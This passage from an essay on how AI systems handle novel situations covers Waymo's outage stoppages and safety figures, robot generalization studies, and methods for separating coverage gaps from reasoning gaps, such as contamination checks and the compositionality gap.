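Waymo's account, published three days later, attributes the stoppages to a backlog of requests to remote employees, rather than to the rarity of a citywide traffic light outage, as the novelty premise would predict. Its cars already treated a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, a car asked a remote employee to confirm its decision before it moved. So many cars asked at once that they had to wait in the road for answers.

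Suppose employees can answer 40 requests a minute and ten normally arrive, so no car waits. If the rate rises to 100, 60 cars are waiting after one minute and 600 after ten, although each car is doing what it did the day before. Dark junctions were familiar individually but not in such numbers, so testing one car at one of them, however often, would not have revealed the problem. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could act more decisively, and that it was revising a confirmation rule dating from its early, more cautious operations.

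### Safety figures beside the failures

These cases are weak evidence of how often driverless cars crash compared with people. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and adjusts the human crash rates to match the places where Waymo drives. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and was not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types. Waymo's own safety page, covering 96 million miles through June 2025, reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 80% fewer with any injury.

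The company produced both sets of figures, although it must report crashes to the regulator and others can check the counts. The figures are also too small to show whether the death rate differs from that of ordinary traffic, which, at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would have caused only about one death over that distance.

So the cars fail in new situations, as the argument predicts, but are still safer on average than human drivers in the same cities. This is possible because most human crashes happen in ordinary situations, when the driver is distracted, drunk, tired or speeding. The cars gain far more safety by avoiding these crashes than they lose by mishandling rare situations, such as a truck being towed backwards. The average would be less reassuring if the rare failures were much more severe, or if one software error affected a whole fleet at once.

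### Pretrained models and simulated rare events in cars

Waymo and its competitors now use broad pretraining to handle events that their own cars have rarely encountered. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 Waymo article, describes a system with two parts. One combines data from the car's sensors and reacts quickly. The other is a slower model, built with Google's Gemini, that adds general knowledge from text and pictures. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the fast part may detect a lane with enough room to pass, while the slower part recognizes that driving past the fire is unsafe.

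Burning cars are rare in driving records but appear in a great deal of text and video. Pretraining on that material is the clearest way breadth might weaken the novelty premise for driving. The model must still recognize the fire, though, and most of the best models' errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception.

Companies also simulate rare events. In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on large amounts of video. The simulator generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record in scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Older simulators mainly replayed or altered scenes that the fleet had recorded.

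A simulator can give a car thousands of tries at a situation it may meet only once. The value of that practice depends on whether a simulated tornado, for example, looks and moves like a real one, and engineers have few real recordings to compare it with. They also have to think of the situation themselves or let the simulator produce it by chance. Someone had probably thought of dark traffic lights long before December 2025, but the queue of requests was in another part of the business.

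### Robots in new places

Robotics raises the same question about unfamiliar surroundings more directly. A model may have been trained on everything written about kitchens, but very little of that text explains how hard to pull a particular drawer.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how the range of training places affects success in new ones. People demonstrated simple tasks, such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, with hand-held grippers that recorded their movements. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The shortfall from perfect performance in new places followed roughly a power law,

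shortfall = c × N^(−b),

where N is the number of training environments and c and b depend on the task. Suppose that b is 0.5 and that a robot succeeds 80% of the time after training in 8 rooms. It will need 32 rooms to reach 90%, 128 to reach 95% and more than 3,000 to reach 99%.

More demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Varying the rooms and objects helped much more, just as new combinations had helped more than repeated pictures in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots on two further tasks, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. The method worked well only when the robots' vision network had been pretrained on ordinary pictures, so the breadth came from general pictures as well as varied rooms.

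Each of Lin's robots performed one short task. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that can control a robot for 10 to 15 minutes as it tidies a kitchen or bedroom in a home it has never seen. The model learned from about 400 hours of robots working in roughly 100 homes, but this data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of its training. The rest came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks, pictures with text from the web, and lists of the steps in a job.

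Performance in new homes improved with the number of training homes. With about 100, the model did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings were barely a handicap for these jobs. Leaving out the data from other robots made the model clearly worse. Leaving out the web data made little difference to ordinary tidying, but the model then had more trouble when someone asked for an unfamiliar kind of object. This suggests that web pretraining mainly helps a robot recognize objects, while it learns how to move from robot data. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that π0.5 still made mistakes in both.

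Its successor π0.7, from April 2026, is an unusually clear example of a model combining parts that were scarce in its training data. According to TechCrunch, the model could use an air fryer although the company's researchers found only two relevant episodes in its robot data. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer shut, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle into one. In an early trial the model succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving their description of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have been capable of the necessary movements, and most of the early failures happened because it did not connect them to the request.

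That is impressive for one appliance, but it required people to watch the robot fail and reword the instructions. The result is also weak evidence about long plans, which the robot-control models in Duggan's Tower of Hanoi experiment could not carry out without a separate planner.

### Why mathematics and driving differ

Checking changes what a low success rate means. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

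1 − (1 − p)^n.

In mathematics, a 10% success rate can be excellent if a checker can pick out a correct attempt, because 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. A car has to get every event right. If it handles each unusual event correctly with an independent probability of 99.9%, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 of them, which may be unacceptable on the road.

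The first formula assumes that the model has some chance of success on each attempt. If it lacks an idea that the proof needs, more attempts will not help, and nobody can tell from a string of failures whether the next attempt will succeed.

Alpöge and Claude could also spend six weeks on one question. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour, by contrast, covers about 13 metres every second, which leaves no time for long written reasoning about an object in front of it. Waymo's slower model can therefore help only with things the car detects early enough.

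The written record also covers mathematics much more fully than driving. Mathematicians publish their methods in full, and a proof consists of symbols that a language model can read directly. Most of what a driver knows about how vehicles move has never been written down, so companies have to collect it by driving. Household robots are closer to cars in this respect, although their mistakes usually do less harm, since a robot that drops a spoon can pick it up and try again.

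A self-driving car can do something like abandoning a proof attempt, because it can stop and wait for help. Abandoning a proof wastes only computing time, but the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco got in other people's way.

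## How to tell a coverage gap from a reasoning gap

Reports that an AI system failed on something new usually don't make clear how new the situation was or why the system failed. When Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the software had been trained on too few such scenes or had misapplied what it had learned. Someone who can test the system further can often find out by measuring how new the situation is and then changing one thing at a time.

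### Measuring how new an item is

The most common check looks for text that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a graded version, which cuts a question into 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculates

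overlap = pieces found in the training data / all pieces.

A question counts as clean if less than 20% of its pieces occur in the data, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. For example, if 36 of a question's 40 pieces occur in the data, the overlap is 90% and the question is dirty.

Rewording a copied question can hide it from this check. Fifty characters hold about eight English words, so changing every eighth word can bring the overlap close to zero. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates in Olmo 3's training data that had escaped its developers' filters this way. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic examples can remain after developers have removed every copy of a question.

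Searching by meaning finds more of this material but also returns texts on the same topic that don't help solve the problem. The texts most similar to the MuSR problems included no duplicates, and when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on them, its score barely changed.

If the training data are secret, testers can look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that uses the order of the questions in a published file. The order is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file has only a 1% chance of giving the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. The test misses questions that appeared in training one at a time, reworded or in another format.

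Testers can also choose items that should be absent from the training data, but each method has a weakness. A question written after training ended may still have an old solution. Dates can also be wrong, as they were for some of the later text that leaked into talkie. A hidden test set keeps the answers secret but does not stop developers from training on very similar problems.

Generated variants, which change the names or numbers in a known problem, can show whether a model memorized the answer but not whether it memorized the method. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) changed one number in each of 1,200 school mathematics problems. Most models did about as well as on the originals, so memorized answers could explain little of their success. They could still have memorized the methods, since only the numbers were new.

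To detect shallow generalization, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second test from the same field, one on which the model already scores well above chance.

### Reading novelty from inside the model

A method from June 2026 measures how unusual an input is by its effect on the model's internal activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. An unfamiliar input tends to need more features, or rarer ones, and the description may still fit badly. Their "energy score" combines these signs:

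energy = misfit / typical misfit + sum over features of [strength × log((1 − p) / p)],

where p is the share of training examples on which a feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength, one active on half of them adds nothing, and one active on 90% subtracts 2.2 times its strength.

Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small model trained only on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes. The stories had an average energy of 527.9, compared with 568.7 when half the words contained a typo, 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. With typos in 80% of the words, a threshold of two standard deviations above the average classified 97.7% of the clean texts and 99.8% of the altered ones correctly. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped considerably.

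The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on most frontier models. The best threshold also depends on the kind of change. Because the formula adds up features one by one, it may give a low score to a new combination of common features, the kind of novelty Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about. The energy score was almost uncorrelated with two older measures of novelty, so an input that looks unusual on one measure can look ordinary on another.

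A novelty score also doesn't explain why a model failed. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%, but GPT-5-thinking-nano's only from 91.3% to 86.5%. Both models received equally altered questions, so the difference must come from how well each model could handle them.

### Four steps to a cause

Four steps can narrow down the cause of a failure like the earlier one, in which the assistant recommends a 22:40 bus after a film that ends at 22:50.

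1. Test each piece alone. Ask when the film ends, when the last bus leaves, and whether someone who is free at 22:50 can catch a bus at 22:40.
2. Supply the missing piece in the prompt. If the assistant had the wrong departure time, give it the timetable and ask the original question again.
3. Keep the pieces and change only their arrangement. Mention the bus before the film, or ask which films end early enough for the last bus.
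4. Change the memory, tools and thinking time. Let the assistant take notes, look up the timetable or write out its reasoning.

If the assistant fails on a piece but succeeds once the prompt contains it, the failure came from a coverage gap. If it gets every piece right but still recommends the bus, it has a reasoning gap, which the last two steps help to locate. The fourth step can also show that the harness caused the failure, as with GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3.

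The second step needs control conditions, because any extra text might help a model by making it work more carefully. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A stronger model divided each mathematics problem into intermediate steps, and the model under test received different kinds of help. The table shows how many problems two small models solved in at least one of eight attempts. One model worked on the main set and the other on problems from AIME, a school competition.

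| Help in the prompt | Main set (354 problems) | AIME (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| A plan for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| General advice to work in steps | 96 | 5 |
| The right plan | 123 | 17 |
| The right plan with wrong answers to its steps | 119 | 14 |
| The right plan with the right answers | 140 | 15 |

A plan for the wrong problem and general advice helped little or not at all, so the improvement came from the content of the right plan. On the AIME problems, adding the answers to the steps did not help further, so the model's main difficulty there was apparently knowing which steps to take.

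A model may fail to use information it has been given. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) studied models that searched for evidence to answer multi-step science questions. When a model answered wrongly, its search had found the evidence for the final answer in 87.3% of cases on average, so more searching would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the third step. They joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Models solved the second problem almost as well alongside an independent problem as they did by itself. Some did clearly worse when the second problem depended on the first, even after solving the first correctly, so the extra text alone could not explain their errors.

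### The compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* quantifies the first step. It is the share of items that a model gets wrong despite answering every part correctly. Press and colleagues introduced it in 2022, when they found that GPT-3 models often failed two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts even though they could answer each part separately.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of task, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, but did not shrink between the 70-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Thinking time may explain much of that difference, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the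 two models for anyone to be sure.

These percentages count only items whose parts the model got right. Other researchers subtract the score on the whole from the share of all items with both parts right, which gives a smaller number for the same results. If a model gets both parts right on 80% of all items, and the whole right as well on 60% of all items, the gap is 20 points by subtraction but 25% of the items whose parts it got right. Comparisons between studies therefore have to use the same definition.

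Wang and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a model had to fail even when given the plan and the answers to its steps. Across six models, 33–48% of the problems met this condition, or 24–37% after apparent grading errors were removed. These shares do not apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers chose problems that one small model could solve step by step but not as a whole. They also did not test the final step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, so some of these failures may be coverage gaps in that step.

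At least one problem clearly shows a failure of this kind. Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but it failed the whole problem all eight times even when given the answers to those steps. Another model solved the problem in six of eight attempts with the same help, so that information was enough to solve it.

### What the parts predict

Suppose that a model answers the first part of a set of questions correctly 96% of the time and the second part 90% of the time. If its errors on the two parts are independent, it should get the whole right on

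0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%

of the questions. If it scores only 60%, missing parts do not explain the remaining 26.4 points. Hosseini and colleagues used this kind of estimate for their paired problems.

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that combine common sense with one arithmetic operation. In one question, the model has to decide which tools in a garage are electrical and then count them. Phi-3.5 MoE scored 96.1% on the common-sense parts alone and 91.1% on the arithmetic alone. Multiplying those scores gives an expected 87.5% on the combined questions, but the model scored 61.7%.

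However, errors are often correlated, because a model that knows one fact about a subject is more likely to know another. This hardly matters when the model gets one part right on 96% of questions and the other on 90%, because it must then get both right on between 86% of questions, if the errors never coincide, and 90%, if they coincide as often as possible.

When a model scores lower on the parts of a question, multiplying those scores can give a badly wrong estimate of how often it gets both parts right. Alazraki and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model on Bamboogle, a set of two-step knowledge questions. It scored 63.2% on the first part, 45.6% on the second and 36.8% on the whole question. It got both parts right on 42.4% of the questions, so its score on the whole question fell 5.6 points short. Multiplying the part scores gives an estimate of only 28.8%, which would make the model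 seem to do 8 points better than its parts allowed.

Counting the questions with both parts right solves this problem but creates another if the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each part of every question right. In a single trial, it will get both parts right on 81% of the questions. When it answers those same questions in full, it will be right only 81% of the time, because it can get either part wrong on the new attempt. This looks like a compositionality gap of 19%, although the model has no special trouble combining the parts.

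Repeated trials deal with both problems. The tester estimates the model's success rate on each part of a question, multiplies those rates together, and averages the products across questions. The pass mark also matters. If one success in eight attempts counts as mastery, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will pass 57% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* uses a stricter mark that requires the model to be right every time.

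Testing people on the same questions helps check whether the whole question is fair, since it may be ambiguous or harder than its parts suggest. In *AgentCoMa*, people without specialist training scored 84.4% on the common-sense parts, 89.4% on the arithmetic parts and 82.8% on the whole questions. They were worse than Phi-3.5 MoE at both parts but 21 points better at combining them. Nobody received both a whole question and its parts, and participants could not use calculators or search the web. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores illustrate the method rather than show what current models can do.

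### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

The first step can be misleading when a fact is in the training data but rare. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original text up to the point where the fact appeared and having it continue the text or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact elsewhere by asking about it in both directions without that text, for example where the band Oasis first played and which band first played at that club.

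GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. The gap between storage and recall was largest for rare facts, which came from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these facts, compared with 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

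A tester who asked only the plain question would mistake many of these failures for missing knowledge. When allowed to think before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving the first token of the answer as a hint recovered about 60% of the failures that thinking could also recover, and 27–34% of the others. Some of the answers recovered in this second group may be guesses, since the first few letters of a name rule out most alternatives.

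Such a failure fits both definitions, because the model learned the fact but it was too rare in training to recall easily. It is most useful to classify the failure by what fixes it. If the model can recall the fact by thinking longer, without new information, the failure is better treated as a reasoning gap, even if the fact's rarity caused it.

### Naming the cure beforehand

Some failures that look like reasoning gaps may be partly due to coverage. Alazraki and colleagues found signs that questions mixing common sense and arithmetic are relatively rare in training data, and they suggest that this contributes to the models' poor scores. But if practice at combining two particular skills counts as a skill of its own, no result could count against the claim that every reasoning gap is really a coverage gap, because any failure on a new combination would be a coverage gap by definition.

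The distinction is testable only if the tester lists the pieces and names the fix before running the test. If a model scores 96% and 90% on the pieces but 60% on the whole task, someone might predict that listing the relevant facts in the prompt will raise the 60% to about 86%. If the score stays at 60%, the prediction was wrong. Someone who still blames missing data can then propose a different fix, such as 100 worked examples of other combinations, but has to say in advance how much those examples should help. Otherwise they can respond to every failure by asking for ten times as many examples.

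If more training examples help, that does not prove the model was missing one of the pieces it needed. Qu's combined examples taught small models to combine two operations they could already perform separately. Training data can therefore fix a reasoning gap, while a timetable in the prompt can only fix a gap in what the model knows about buses.

### Whether one test predicts another

A model that passes a test of one kind of novelty may still fail a test of another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone is playing an instrument" follows from "someone is playing a guitar". They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few examples from one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others. One OPT model with 30 billion weights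 scored 86.0% on one of these collections and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

Boglioni and colleagues measured the scores repeatedly during training. Like Fang and colleagues in their study of CLIP, they looked only at the surplus of each score over the one predicted from the original test. If the predictions for two new tests are 70% and 60%, and the model scores 75% and 55%, its surpluses are +5 and −5 points. The researchers then checked whether the surpluses on different tests rose and fell together, and found no stable pattern. The surpluses on two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models.

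The study covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion weights, and the researchers could not rule out that pretraining had included some of the tests. It still gives a reason to repeat the diagnosis for each kind of novelty. For example, a model that copes with longer problems may need a separate test on changed rules before anyone relies on it to handle them.
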